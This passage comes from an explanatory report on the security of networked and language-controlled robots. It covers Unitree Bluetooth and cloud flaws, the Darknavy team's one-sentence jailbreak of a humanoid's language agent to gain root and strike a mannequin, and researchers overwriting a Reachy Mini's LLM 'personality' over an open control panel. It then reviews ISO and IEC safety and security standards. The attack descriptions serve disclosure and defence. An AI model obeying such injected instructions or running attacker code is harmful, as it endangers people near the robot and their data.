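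A third connection matters more for language input. It links the G1's chat service to another outside server, stays open, and can carry transcripts of conversations. The chat service does not check the server's certificate, the digital proof of its identity, so an attacker who got between the two could pose as the server and read or change what passes through.

The researchers told Unitree about their findings before publication. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an article from the Czech robotics institute CIIRC, cautions that the direct public evidence on the G1 still comes mainly from these two papers, and that nobody has replicated it at scale across firmware versions. The article also notes that keeping the robot offline is the surest way to stop its data from leaving, but that an offline robot misses updates, including any that repair the flaws below.

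### One Bluetooth flaw in several models

A new owner connects a Unitree robot to Wi-Fi by sending it the network details over Bluetooth. This step has a command injection flaw, CVE-2025-35027, which can cause the robot to run outside data as a command with root access. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids as affected, because they share firmware.

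An attacker only has to be within Bluetooth range. The robot encrypts its set-up messages, but these models all use the same keys, and Andreas Makris, one of the two researchers who found the flaw, had posted them online in July 2025. The published demonstration only restarts the robot. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could instead install hidden software that sends out data and blocks later updates. An infected robot could also search for others nearby and infect them. Makris was particularly concerned about a British police force that was testing a Go2.

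Makris and Kevin Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025. According to IEEE Spectrum, the company stopped replying in July, and the researchers published their findings on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree posted a statement saying it had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would release them soon. The part IEEE Spectrum quotes does not include a firmware version, which an owner would need to check whether a particular robot was safe.

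INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity agency, gives the flaw a severity of 7.3 out of 10. The version of the scoring system it uses measures effects on data and software but not bodily harm, so the flaw would score the same in a robot that can knock someone over as in a device that can't hurt anyone.

### What the spoken command did in Shanghai

In late 2025, at a Shanghai security event called GEEKCon, researchers from the security firm Darknavy used a spoken command to take over a Unitree humanoid robot, which then walked up to a mannequin and hit it. According to Villpress' *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*, the command exploited a flaw in the robot's AI software while the robot was online. *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), a retelling by the investment firm Activant Capital, adds that the team gained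 access to the operating system and took control of the actuators, the motors that move the robot's joints.

The team's description of its later talk at the CCC hackers' congress shows how these two accounts fit together. The researchers first used the one-sentence jailbreak mentioned earlier, then used the robot's language agent to run their own code as root. In *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025), team member Xiao Xuangan also describes a two-stage hack, in which the attacker takes control remotely, then bypasses the official controller and drives the motors directly.

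The researchers used voice commands to break into the robot, then used root access to make it punch a mannequin. As far as these accounts show, they did not prompt the language model to choose the punch, and they no longer needed the model once they had root access.

The team could also take over robots without voice commands. Qu Shipei, another member of the team, took control of a Unitree humanoid in about a minute in front of Qiao's newspaper colleague. The robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. Qiao mentions no spoken command. The CCC recording page lists flaws in Bluetooth, a longer-range radio link, the video connection and the cloud service. The cloud flaw let the team take over any G1 connected to the internet. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* also reports that attackers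 at the Shanghai tests used voice commands or wireless links, and that hacked robots passed the attack on to others.

Checking who is speaking would have blocked a stranger's sentence, but a trusted user might still read the same sentence aloud from a web page. It would be better to stop the language agent from running arbitrary programs, whoever is talking. Unlike the problem of a guest who asks for a knife, this flaw has an ordinary software fix, though it is unclear from these accounts whether Unitree has made it.

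The Darknavy team also unlocked movements that Unitree had disabled on cheaper models. Someone who controls the robot's main software can bypass any limit that exists only in that software, which is the usual argument for a separate safety controller.

### UniBLEed and its repair

*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026), published in February, described two ways to take over a Go2. One worked over the network without a login, and the other relied on altered data in the owner's phone app. Both takeovers persisted because pressing a button on the robot's handheld controller ran the attacker's code. In August, Laflamme published two more ways to gain root access, under the name UniBLEed. These were on the G1 EDU, which Unitree sells as a separate model from the standard G1.

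The first route, CVE-2026-76639, requires access to the robot's local network. *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (Laskov, 2026) notes that this can be the Wi-Fi network the robot broadcasts. *CVE-2026-76639* (INCIBE, 2026) attributes the flaw to a combination of weaknesses, including a connection that requires no login and a fault in how the chat service handles uploaded files. The chat service is part of the robot's language interface, but the attacker doesn't have to speak or write to the model. Adding chat to a robot also adds network software that can have security flaws.

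CVE-2026-76640, the second route, starts over Bluetooth. The G1 EDU accepted the first set-up messages from anyone nearby, without pairing. To continue, an attacker needed that robot's secret key, which Unitree's cloud service would supply to anybody with a Unitree account, without checking that they owned the robot. Faults in the Wi-Fi set-up code then gave the attacker root access. Laflamme's attack did need an account, as The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) makes clear, although INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes the attack as needing no credentials.

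The attack could spread from one robot to another, but Laflamme tested this on only two G1s in the same room. The 2025 Bluetooth flaw was also in the Wi-Fi set-up function, so Unitree may have fixed that flaw without reviewing the code around it.

Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published, which blocked the demonstrated attack. The Bluetooth route now requires an account linked to the target robot, or a key that the attacker already has. Keys collected before July would presumably still work. The check doesn't protect the network route, which doesn't go through the cloud.

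Both routes also need a firmware fix on the robot. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm that any version included one. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme has not checked this. The article describes the two routes as a single chain, so it is unclear whether the update closes both.

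Unitree handled this report better than the one in 2025. Laflamme praised its security team for responding quickly and earned $6,700 in rewards. According to Qiao, Unitree had set up a security department in the second half of 2025, but two competitors, Deep Robotics and EngineAI, had not yet done so. Darknavy had taken control of one of Deep Robotics' robot dogs in an hour.

Owners depend on Unitree's update system to fix every other flaw, but it has a weakness too. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reports that an outsider could obtain the keys that protect the company's firmware updates, alter an update and have a robot accept it as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect every model Unitree was selling in February 2026, though at that time there was no publicly documented way to insert an altered update into the normal update process.

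### A robot dog and a vacuum cleaner

Ghost Robotics makes the Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. Three researchers found flaws in version 5.5.0 of its controller app, and INCIBE published an advisory, which Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises. The first flaw, CVE-2026-12989, let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network open its administration page without logging in. They could then watch through the cameras, steer it, change its sensors and trigger the emergency stop.

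An attacker who triggers an emergency stop is mostly a nuisance, unless the robot is needed at that moment. CVE-2026-12991 is worse because an attacker on the local network could cut off the real operator and keep them from taking back control, so the operator might be unable to stop the robot remotely. CVE-2026-12990 lets a modified app join a live session unnoticed. According to INCIBE's advisory, "no solution has been reported at this time."

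Because of a flaw in Shark's robot vacuums, an attacker with physical access only to their own vacuum could have commanded others in the same cloud region. Each vacuum identifies itself to Amazon's cloud with a digital certificate, and SharkNinja, the maker, had given these certificates far too many permissions. A researcher known as tokay0 bought two vacuums, extracted the certificate from one and used it to control the other. On models with the right hardware, this gave access to the live camera, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

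In 24 hours of monitoring one region, the researcher saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers. About 674,000 of those vacuums sent the kind of reply associated with the command feature. These figures count vacuums seen on the network, and the researcher took control of only one. SharkNinja says it has "completely addressed" the problem, and the researcher's records date the fix to 20 July 2026. The company made the change on its servers, so owners didn't have to install anything.

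Central control can therefore expose many robots to the same flaw, but it also makes the flaw easier to repair. One mistake in Shark's cloud exposed vacuums in homes the attacker had never visited, and one change repaired them all at once. An attacker must be on the local network to exploit the Vision 60's flaws, but a repair would probably have to reach each controller or robot separately.

### A social robot with open settings

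The Shanghai attack used language to get into the computer. Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots*, using an ordinary network flaw to change a language model's instructions.

Researchers studied the Reachy Mini Lite, a small talking robot from Pollen Robotics that connects to a PC. Its companion app stores a "personality", a set of standing instructions that goes to a language model in the cloud at the start of each session. When the owner runs the app with its browser control panel, any device on the same network can open the panel and change the personality without a password.

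The researchers first tried to manipulate the model through conversation, but none of their 11 hand-written prompts succeeded. They then replaced the standing instructions through the control panel, once from the PC and once from another device on the Wi-Fi network. Both attempts worked in under two seconds, and the robot began answering in French and then in Spanish.

The comparison between 0 out of 11 and 2 out of 2 is less decisive than it might seem. By the Wilson method described earlier, 11 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, and Akingbola and colleagues themselves warn against reading their result as proof that the model is robust. They do establish that an attacker can skip the conversation and replace the model's standing instructions. The model has no way to identify the new instructions as a stranger's, because they arrive in the same place as its owner's.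 Overwriting the standing instructions also erases any defence written into them.

The robot's memory had a related fault. The tool that stores facts about the user includes a written instruction not to save sensitive data, but only the language model applies it. When the researchers called the storage function directly, it accepted all four kinds of sensitive information they tried, including a health diagnosis and part of a card number.

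The only physical effect in these tests was on what the robot said. Akingbola and colleagues say an attacker might also spy through the camera and microphone or manipulate care-home residents, but they tested neither. Some Wi-Fi networks block traffic between devices, which would stop an attacker on another device. The researchers reported the flaw privately to Pollen Robotics before submitting their paper, in which they mention no fix. They recommend two routine repairs, which are to require a login and, by default, to accept connections only from the PC itself.

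Researchers searched public code repositories for similar robot applications to find out whether the mistake is common. Of 59 candidates, 12 were genuine matches, and the code for 11 of those was still available. Ten of the 11 let anyone on the network change something without logging in. These were hobby and student projects, so the result shows how easily developers make this mistake with popular web tools, but it doesn't measure how many products on sale contain it.

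### What the vulnerability database counts

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a public online database of known security flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they use. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the first counts, which use data up to 16 November.

| What the group counted | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All assessed records: open to attack over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
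| Robot records: open to attack over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot records: confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot records: possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

The 79% figure comes from 1,134 records that include drones and AI software, and only 255 of them are specific to robots. It also combines attacks from anywhere on the internet with attacks from Bluetooth range, although the Shark and UniBLEed cases show how much the two differ for an owner. Of the records outside the 79%, only eight describe flaws that require physical access to the hardware. The other 229 presumably require the attacker to have access to the device already, through a user account or malicious software, for example.

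The count covers only confirmed fixes, so the 128 robot records without one could include flaws that a maker repaired quietly as well as flaws that remain open. For AI software, 90% of records have a confirmed fix. Part of that gap may exist because much AI software is developed in public, where anyone can see a correction, while a robot's owner usually has only the maker's word. Even so, the record for robots is poor, because a buyer who looks up a flaw has about an even chance of finding no evidence of a repair.

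A flaw enters such a database only if somebody gets hold of the product, finds the weakness and publishes it, so cheap, popular robots and makers that attract researchers are more likely to appear. One investigation can also produce several records, as the three for the Vision 60 and the two for UniBLEed show. The totals depend just as much on the rules for what to include. Mayoral-Vilches writes that researchers had already classified more than 1,000 robot vulnerabilities by 2020, about four times the number of robot records in the new database. VicOne, the security vendor behind the flyer demonstration, helped build the new database. The Robot Report describes the company's business as helping robot makers find and manage such risks, which gives it a commercial interest in large numbers, though that isn't evidence that these numbers are wrong. The safety figure in the last row is the group's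 own judgement about what could happen and isn't based on observed attacks.

The database counts each flaw as one record, regardless of how many robots have it or how often criminals exploit it. These numbers therefore don't measure the rate of real attacks. Calculating that rate would require the number of attacks, the number of robots in use and the time they were in use, none of which the database includes.

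It is unclear how many of these robots have been sold, because the published figures are hard to reconcile. heise online's *39C3* reports the Darknavy researchers' figure of more than 50,000 Unitree G1s sold by the end of 2025. Half a year later, Activant Capital put Unitree's total shipments across all models, including robot dogs, at more than 37,000.

### Real attacks and injuries

The best-documented malicious attacks on home robots involve vacuums made by Ecovacs. Activant Capital recounts how strangers took over Deebot vacuums in several US cities, drove them around people's homes, chased pets and shouted abuse through the speakers until the owners unplugged them. The account mentions no injuries. An official record reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) describes a flaw in the Ecovacs phone app that could let an attacker steal login tokens. The record lists version 3.0.0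 as unaffected and does not connect the flaw to the hijackings.

Mayoral-Vilches quotes an earlier survey that found "no major, publicly documented cyberattacks" on humanoids. The official records of the Unitree flaws are consistent with that. According to GCVE (2025), the US cybersecurity agency recorded only proof-of-concept code in September 2025 for CVE-2025-60017, which is closely related to the Bluetooth flaw. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) lists UniBLEed's Bluetooth flaw as absent from the US catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. There is also no public evidence that criminals have used SharkNinja's flaw.

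Xu Zikai of the Darknavy team told Qiao that an out-of-control robot had injured the foot of a person at his company, and that a robot dog had slammed into children at a Beijing robot conference in August 2025. Xu did not describe either incident as an attack. No injury from a malicious attack on a robot of this kind appears in any of these accounts or official records. Such an attack could go unrecognized, however, because a hacked robot and a faulty one can look identical to the person they hit, and telling them apart afterwards requires logs that an intruder with root access may be able to erase.

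## What robot safety standards say about security and voice commands

A maker that wants to keep intruders out of its robot and stop it from obeying the wrong person would normally start with the safety standard for that type of robot. The ISO committee TC 299 writes most of these standards. ISO lists 34 published standards for the committee and 23 in development.

ISO sells the full texts of its robot safety standards. Free previews contain the scope, the table of contents and some of the definitions, but not most of the requirements. Outsiders learn about those mainly from people who helped write a standard or bought a copy.

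Whether a standard covers a robot depends mostly on where the robot works and who can get near it, and hardly at all on how it receives commands.

### Industrial robots and ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. ISO published new editions of both its parts in 2025. Part 1 is for robot makers and treats the robot as an unfinished machine. Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that give the robot a gripper and a task and install it in a workplace. According to Intertek's *ISO 10218 Update*, the US version, R15.06-2025, adopts both parts in a single document with no national deviations, so any gap in the ISO text is also in the American one.

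The previous editions, from 2011, had no cybersecurity rules. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the old and new editions clause by clause and report that makers must now assess cyber threats. The new clause also calls for secure communication interfaces, user authentication and encryption. Encryption, and perhaps the other two, is mandatory only if the assessment finds that a threat could create a risk. Integrators must also assess threats and take measures to prevent unauthorised access to the controls. Their manual must explain the protections they installed, such as firewalls, and what the user must do, such as install updates.

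The clause for makers takes up less than one page of the more than 90 in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), since the table of contents shows it starting on the same page as the next clause. In ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, a functional safety engineer from the chip maker Analog Devices who sat on the committee writes that it is "always controversial" whether a safety standard should deal with cybersecurity. The new edition refers to IEC TS 63074, a specification on the security of safety controls, which defers to the industrial security series IEC 62443. The engineer wanted more emphasis on IEC 62443. The working group is preparing ISO 20218-3, which will give further guidance.

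Part 1's foreword limits the new cybersecurity requirements "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". That clearly covers an attacker who reprograms an arm over the network or switches off its speed limit. It probably doesn't cover the status reports that Unitree's G1 sends to outside servers, because sending data doesn't affect how the robot moves.

Two other changes protect the safety functions themselves. Software that stores safety settings, such as a speed limit, must generate a checksum, a short number calculated from the settings that shows whether anyone has altered them. Safety messages sent over a network need protection against corruption, delay and forgery. According to the ELE Times article, the committee concentrated on the "black channel" approach, in which the devices at each end check the messages without relying on the network in between. These rules would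 help against the command that turns off obstacle avoidance on Unitree's Go2 only if Unitree had classed obstacle avoidance as a safety function.

Hartmann and colleagues describe no rule on speech, natural language or learned behaviour, and no clause title in Part 1 mentions any of them. The long drafting process is a likely reason. IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) says that experts from more than 20 countries spent close to eight years revising the 2011 edition, so much of the work came before language models could plan a robot's actions.

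### Is a spoken order a control input?

ISO 10218 has detailed rules about control, which could still cover voice commands if speaking to a robot counts as controlling it.

Part 1 lists single point of control as a safety function, next to speed monitoring and the restart interlock. While somebody operates the robot from one place, such as a handheld control unit, no other source should be able to start it moving. An ISO draft had listed this under ordinary controls, so the committee seems to have given it more weight. Safety functions have to meet a stated reliability level. If single point of control applied to speech, the mechanism that keeps a second speaker from taking over would need the same kind of evidence of reliability as a speed limit.

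Hartmann and colleagues report that Part 2 also sets conditions for activating remote control over a network and gives priority to local control. A wireless handheld unit must pair with the robot, detect a lost signal and identify exactly which robot it controls.

Speech alone fails all three of these tests. A voice isn't paired with the robot, so anyone within earshot can command it. A robot that hears nothing can't tell whether the operator is silent or it can no longer hear them. One "come here" may reach two robots in the same room. If test laboratories treated the microphone as a wireless control unit, many voice interfaces would probably fail.

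The definition of a robot in Part 2 supports this reading because it includes "the means to teach or program the robot, including any communications interface" (ISO, 2025). A microphone and its speech software seem to fit that description when people use them to give the robot new tasks. If so, the threat assessment would have to include them.

A narrower reading is also possible, and makers have an incentive to prefer it. In automatic mode, an industrial robot runs a task program that somebody has already approved, and the program may use sensor data. A maker could argue that the language model is part of the program and that a spoken sentence is data, like a camera image of a part on a conveyor belt. On this view, the only person who controls the robot is whoever switched it to automatic mode.

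Neither reading works for every kind of input. A spoken "start" does the same job as a button, so it would be strange to exempt it just because it is spoken. "Bring me the knife" starts a movement but also sets the task, so it's partly control and partly programming. A sign that the robot reads through its camera is the hardest case, since nobody would call a sign a control station. The threat assessment could cover the sign, but only if the assessor thinks of it. The public scope, definitions and clause titles don't settle these questions, so two laboratories could reasonably disagree.

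Even the broad reading might not stop the wrong person from giving the robot orders, because user authentication normally identifies an account or a device. In the earlier example, the owner has already logged in to the robot when the guest asks it for a knife. The standard would need a rule that links each order to a person, and Hartmann and colleagues describe no such rule.

Part 2 conflicts more fundamentally with language commands because it has the integrator assess a robot application, which ISO defines to include the task program and the workpieces as well as the robot. The workpiece affects the risk, and ISO contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with a box of paper tissues, which is large but harmless. By the same logic, a person who says "knife" instead of "cup" has changed the application. Hartmann and colleagues note that changes to the application are among the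 22 tasks that the integrator's risk assessment must now consider, up from ten in 2011. A robot with a language model could face such a change with every command, whereas the drafters presumably had in mind an engineer who refits the robot from time to time.

An integrator could solve this by approving a fixed list of skills and objects and preventing the model from using anything else. The student team's Toyota robot, with its 12 ready-made skills, already works partly this way. This approach would fit the standard well, but the robot would lose much of the flexibility that makes a language interface worth having.

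### Service robots and ISO 13482

ISO 10218 applies to workplaces where public access is barred or restricted and the people allowed in are working adults. It doesn't apply to service robots or consumer products, because members of the public can get near them. ISO 13482 covers many of those robots.

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 was still current in June 2026. It covers "personal care robots", according to *Robotics*, a page from DIN, the German standards body. The next edition covers service robots more generally, and some pages already refer to it as if it were published. Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, for example, advertises a webinar on the "updated EN ISO 13482:2026 standard". But in June 2026, ISO's official catalogue entry, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, still showed a final draft awaiting formal approval. The draft reached that stage on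 24 July 2025, according to a separate ISO listing. A maker should check the catalogue for a publication date before relying on the new edition.

ISO's enquiry draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), lists cybersecurity and data protection among the subjects new to the standard, so the 2014 edition has no clause on either. The new clause is again only about a page long. One part covers data privacy and security, and another covers access privileges and stable operation. Because it includes privacy, the clause could apply to data that a robot sends out, which the ISO 10218 clause probably doesn't cover.

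Two other clauses in the draft, "Protection against unauthorized use" and "Autonomous decisions and actions", come closer to language input than anything in ISO 10218. Their full wording is behind the paywall, and the final text may differ from the 2024 draft. The exact verbs will matter because ISO's drafting rules use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

The draft's public definitions give some idea of how these clauses might apply to speech. They define a command device as a "device that enables the operator or a user to control the robot", which, taken literally, includes a microphone. However, a note on manual controls describes a command device as one or more manual controls attached to a panel or housing, which seems to fit buttons and joysticks better.

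Autonomous mode is defined as a mode in which the robot carries out its mission without direct human intervention, and the example given is a service robot waiting for a command. A home robot listening for a spoken order is therefore already in autonomous mode. Its maker could treat the order as an event that the robot responds to, rather than as a person operating a command device.

That might not be a bad outcome. A rule on autonomous decisions could cover whether the robot should have handed over the knife at all, while a rule on unauthorised use would cover only whether the speaker had permission. The first rule would also help when an authorised user misspeaks or the model misunderstands.

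The draft excludes several of the robots in which researchers have found flaws. It leaves cleaning robots, such as the Shark and Ecovacs vacuums, to other standards. It also excludes military and "public force" robots, which would rule out the Vision 60s that armed forces use and, most likely, the Go2 that a British police force was testing. Toys, flying robots and anything faster than 20 kilometres an hour are also outside its scope. Because the draft primarily covers human safety, it would have little bearing on a robot that throws away somebody's keys.

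### Humanoids at work and the planned common standard

No existing safety standard fully covers humanoids in factories. BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, the proposal that started work on a new standard, explains why. ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that have to balance, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial workplaces.

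ISO 25785-1 is intended to fill this gap. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. In June 2026, it was a committee draft out for consultation. Novanta, which takes part in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication in about mid-2028. A second part, on integration, will follow.

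The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under a person's control. A humanoid that finds its own way after someone says "fetch the crate" is covered, but one that a remote operator steers the whole time is not. A robot that takes orders like "left" and "faster" might also be excluded, because the speaker is controlling its speed and direction. The draft's public scope mentions neither cybersecurity nor language, but the draft may still address them, since ISO 10218 covers cybersecurity without mentioning it in its scope.

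A stop command can also be dangerous when a robot has to balance. Cutting power to an arm bolted to the floor is usually safe, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. The false warnings in Steinberg and Gal's experiment are therefore more serious, at least for a robot that responds to an emergency by cutting power to its legs. Letting anyone stop the robot by voice would be sensible only if the robot responded by standing still or lowering itself to the ground.

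TC 299 is also working on ISO 25874, a common standard that was still a working draft in June 2026. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, it would contain safety requirements that industrial and service robots share. Its scope excludes industrial robots that ISO 10218 covers and service robots that ISO 13482 covers, so a rule on voice commands in ISO 25874 would not apply to a home humanoid under ISO 13482 unless the service-robot group copied or cited it. The common standard still seems an obvious place for such a rule, because the same speech software can run on both industrial and service robots.

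The committee has some of the contacts it would need to write such a rule. It has formal links with the international committees on artificial intelligence and on user interfaces. One of its working groups deals with datasets for humanoids, but none has speech or language in its title.

### One humanoid in a factory, a shop and a home

The ISO standard that applies to a humanoid robot depends on the customer, even when every customer buys the same robot with the same microphone and language model.

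| Place | Published standard, June 2026 | Its cybersecurity rules | Standard in preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory closed to the public | ISO 10218, though not for the risks of walking | Yes, where they affect safety | ISO 25785-1 |
| Shop with customers | ISO 13482 (2014), if the robot counts as a personal care robot | None | New ISO 13482, which includes professional service robots |
| Home | ISO 13482 (2014), if the robot counts as a personal care robot | None | New ISO 13482, which includes personal service robots |

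As of June 2026, the factory standard was the only one in the table with cybersecurity rules in a published edition. This is unfortunate because few people can speak to a factory robot, and most of them are employees. Anyone who enters a shop can speak to its robot, and a home robot can hear children, visitors and the television.

In North America, the shop's robot and the home's robot could also fall under UL 3300, a safety standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. Intertek names both UL 3300 and ISO 13482 as North American requirements for service robots. UL 3300 covers robots that talk, but it doesn't necessarily require them to check who is speaking.

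The line between factory and shop is also less clear than the table suggests. Part 2 of ISO 10218 defines an industrial environment as a workplace where public access is restricted or where members of the public wouldn't reasonably be expected during the robot's task. A locked shop where a humanoid restocks shelves at night could meet that definition. When the same robot answers customers' questions there the next morning, it is a service robot. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 applies to a robot with several intended uses if any one of them is within its scope, so the night work wouldn't exempt this robot.

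### Keeping AI out of the safety functions

Robot standards deal with the AI model indirectly, through safety functions that must work whatever the model does. Part 1 of ISO 10218 has clauses on emergency stops, stopping distances, and limits on how fast and where the robot can move. ISHN's *Updated standard for industrial robots covers safety, offers clarification* reports that the US edition has more than 30 safety functions, up from two or three in the 2012 version.

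The main argument for keeping AI out of safety functions is that nobody can yet supply the required proof. Safety functions on most industrial robots must reach performance level *d* or equivalent. The lower level *b* is enough for small, slow robots, with a moving mass of at most 10 kilograms, a maximum force of 50 newtons and a top speed of 250 millimetres per second. The required level does not depend on how the robot gets its instructions.

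The committee's debate about redundancy is an example of what such proof involves. The 2011 edition generally required a design that could survive a single fault, which usually meant two channels. The new edition also accepts a single channel that tests itself, provided its rate of dangerous failures stays below the limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. In the ELE Times article's example, which just meets the limit, the channel runs for an average of 62 years before a dangerous failure, and its self-tests catch 90% of such failures.

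The engineer who wrote the article supported the change because systematic faults are a bigger concern in complex technology than random hardware failures, and a second channel mostly helps with random failures. The same reasoning is a strong argument against relying on a language model, because two copies of one model are likely to misread the same sentence in the same way. Such misreadings also can't be expressed as a failure rate per hour.

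The international AI committee has not completely banned AI from safety functions. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, discusses AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI-controlled machine, and AI used to develop safety functions. The report isn't binding, but ISO and IEC began a follow-up, TS 22440, to set requirements that manufacturers can follow.

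A language-controlled robot built to ISO 10218 would normally use the second arrangement, in which a conventional safety controller guards a machine that the AI directs. This arrangement is also more practical because, if the safety functions don't depend on the model, a maker can replace the model without having to prove them again. Novanta says the humanoid group wants to leave room for rapid advances in AI-driven control by defining safety outcomes and letting manufacturers decide how to achieve them.

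As discussed earlier, a safety controller should catch a robot dog that charges at somebody, and the rules that protect safety settings from tampering would make its limits harder to switch off. It works less well for the knife. Part 2 of ISO 10218 includes guidance on how much force and pressure 29 regions of the body can tolerate. A robot can limit its force, but the pressure also depends on the area of contact:

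pressure = force ÷ area

Suppose the robot pushes on a person with 50 newtons, the most that the small-robot category allows. A blunt gripper with a contact area of one square centimetre exerts a pressure of 50 newtons per square centimetre. If the robot is holding a knife, the part of the blade that touches the person might be one centimetre long and a tenth of a millimetre wide. The area is then 0.01 square centimetres and the pressure is 5,000 newtons per square centimetre, a hundred times higher. The force is the same in both cases, so a force limit alone would allow both.

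Under ISO 10218, the integrator assesses the gripper and the workpiece in advance and records the contact areas in the manual. The assessment remains valid as long as nobody can change the workpiece with a voice or language command.

A safety function that kept knives out of the robot's hand would have to recognise knives, and one that ignored unauthorised speakers would have to recognise voices. Both tasks now usually depend on learned models, so strict separation rules out the most direct technical defences against a wrong order, unless makers can prove that a small, single-purpose recognition model is reliable enough to be part of a safety function. This would be far easier to prove than the reliability of a general language model, and TS 22440 will have to address this kind of proof if the standards are to cover more than speed, force and distance.

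## What cybersecurity standards require of a networked robot

Robot safety standards contain at most about a page on security and leave the details to separate cybersecurity standards. Two cases are useful for testing those cybersecurity standards. In the first, a stranger takes over the robot through Bluetooth, as researchers have done with several Unitree models. In the second, a stranger walks into the kitchen and asks the robot for a knife.

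Cybersecurity standards have many rules that guard against the Bluetooth attacker by requiring devices, accounts and software to prove their identity. They have almost no rules on who may give a machine a spoken order. The exceptions are two documents on voice assistants from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of which is still a draft.

| Document | What it covers | Latest known status |
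|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443 | Industrial control systems | Published in parts since 2009 |
| IEC TS 63074 | Security of machines' safety controls | Published 2023 |
| EN 50742 | Corruption of machines' software and data | Final draft in formal vote, October 2026 |
| ETSI EN 303 645 | Connected consumer devices | Published |
| EN 18031 | Radio equipment | Published 2024 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | AI models and systems | Published December 2025 |
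| ETSI TS 103 927 | Voice-controlled consumer devices | Published January 2024 |
| ETSI EN 304 631 | Virtual assistants for the home | Draft in enquiry and vote, summer 2026 |

### Zones and conduits in a robot cell

IEC 62443 has separate parts for plant owners, integrators and equipment suppliers. An engineer divides a system into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and identifies the conduits, or controlled connections, between them. The engineer then uses a risk assessment to set a target security level for each zone and conduit.

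The levels differ in the attacker they protect against. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse, and level 2 against deliberate misuse by someone with general skills, simple means and little motivation. Level 3 protects against attackers who know industrial automation and have moderate resources, and level 4 against highly motivated attackers with extensive resources. The levels apply to individual requirements, so calling a whole robot "level 3" means little.

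Take a robot arm behind a fence that accepts spoken requests from the person loading it. An engineer might divide the cell like this, with target levels chosen for the example:

| Zone | Equipment | Target level | What it may send to other zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Microphone, speech computer, link to a cloud language model | 2 | Requests for one of 12 approved skills |
| Control | Robot controller, handheld unit | 2 | Status and position |
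| Safety | Safety controller, emergency stop, fence switch | 3 | Stop signals and speed limits |

An attacker who takes over the speech computer by Bluetooth can listen in and request any of the 12 skills, but as long as the conduit works, they can't send their own commands to the motors or change the speed limit. In the Shanghai attack on a Unitree humanoid, by contrast, full control of the robot's computer also gave the researchers control of its motors.

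Suppose a visitor calls out a request from the other side of the fence. The speech computer turns it into an approved skill, and the robot controller correctly verifies that the message came from the speech computer. Security engineers would call the speech computer a "confused deputy" because it uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. Better encryption between the zones would not prevent this.

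IEC 62443 requires a control system to be able to identify and authenticate human users on every interface that gives them access. From security level 2, it must identify each user individually. Read literally, this could include a microphone. But like the user authentication in ISO 10218, the requirement doesn't require the system to link each sentence to the person who logged in.

The series is also a poor fit for homes because it relies on a plant owner to approve the risk assessment, and few households could do that.

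### Tracing a threat to a safety function

IEC TS 63074 narrows the question to attacks that could stop a machine's safety controls from working. An engineer can apply it by working backwards from a safety function. For a speed limit, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Identify what the function depends on, such as the stored limit, the speed sensor and the signal that cuts power.
2. Look for weaknesses through which someone could alter or block any of these, directly or through another part of the machine.
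3. Work out who could reach each weakness, and from where.
4. Decide what would happen to the speed limit if they succeeded, and add protection where it would fail.

If the robot's main computer can rewrite the speed limit, the Bluetooth attacker can use a flaw in the Wi-Fi set-up to threaten a safety function. A separate controller prevents this if it stores the limit and accepts no changes from the main computer.

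IEC TS 63074 excludes security threats that don't affect safety controls. When a stranger asks a robot for a knife, every safety function still works, so an assessor could apply the specification perfectly and never consider this threat.

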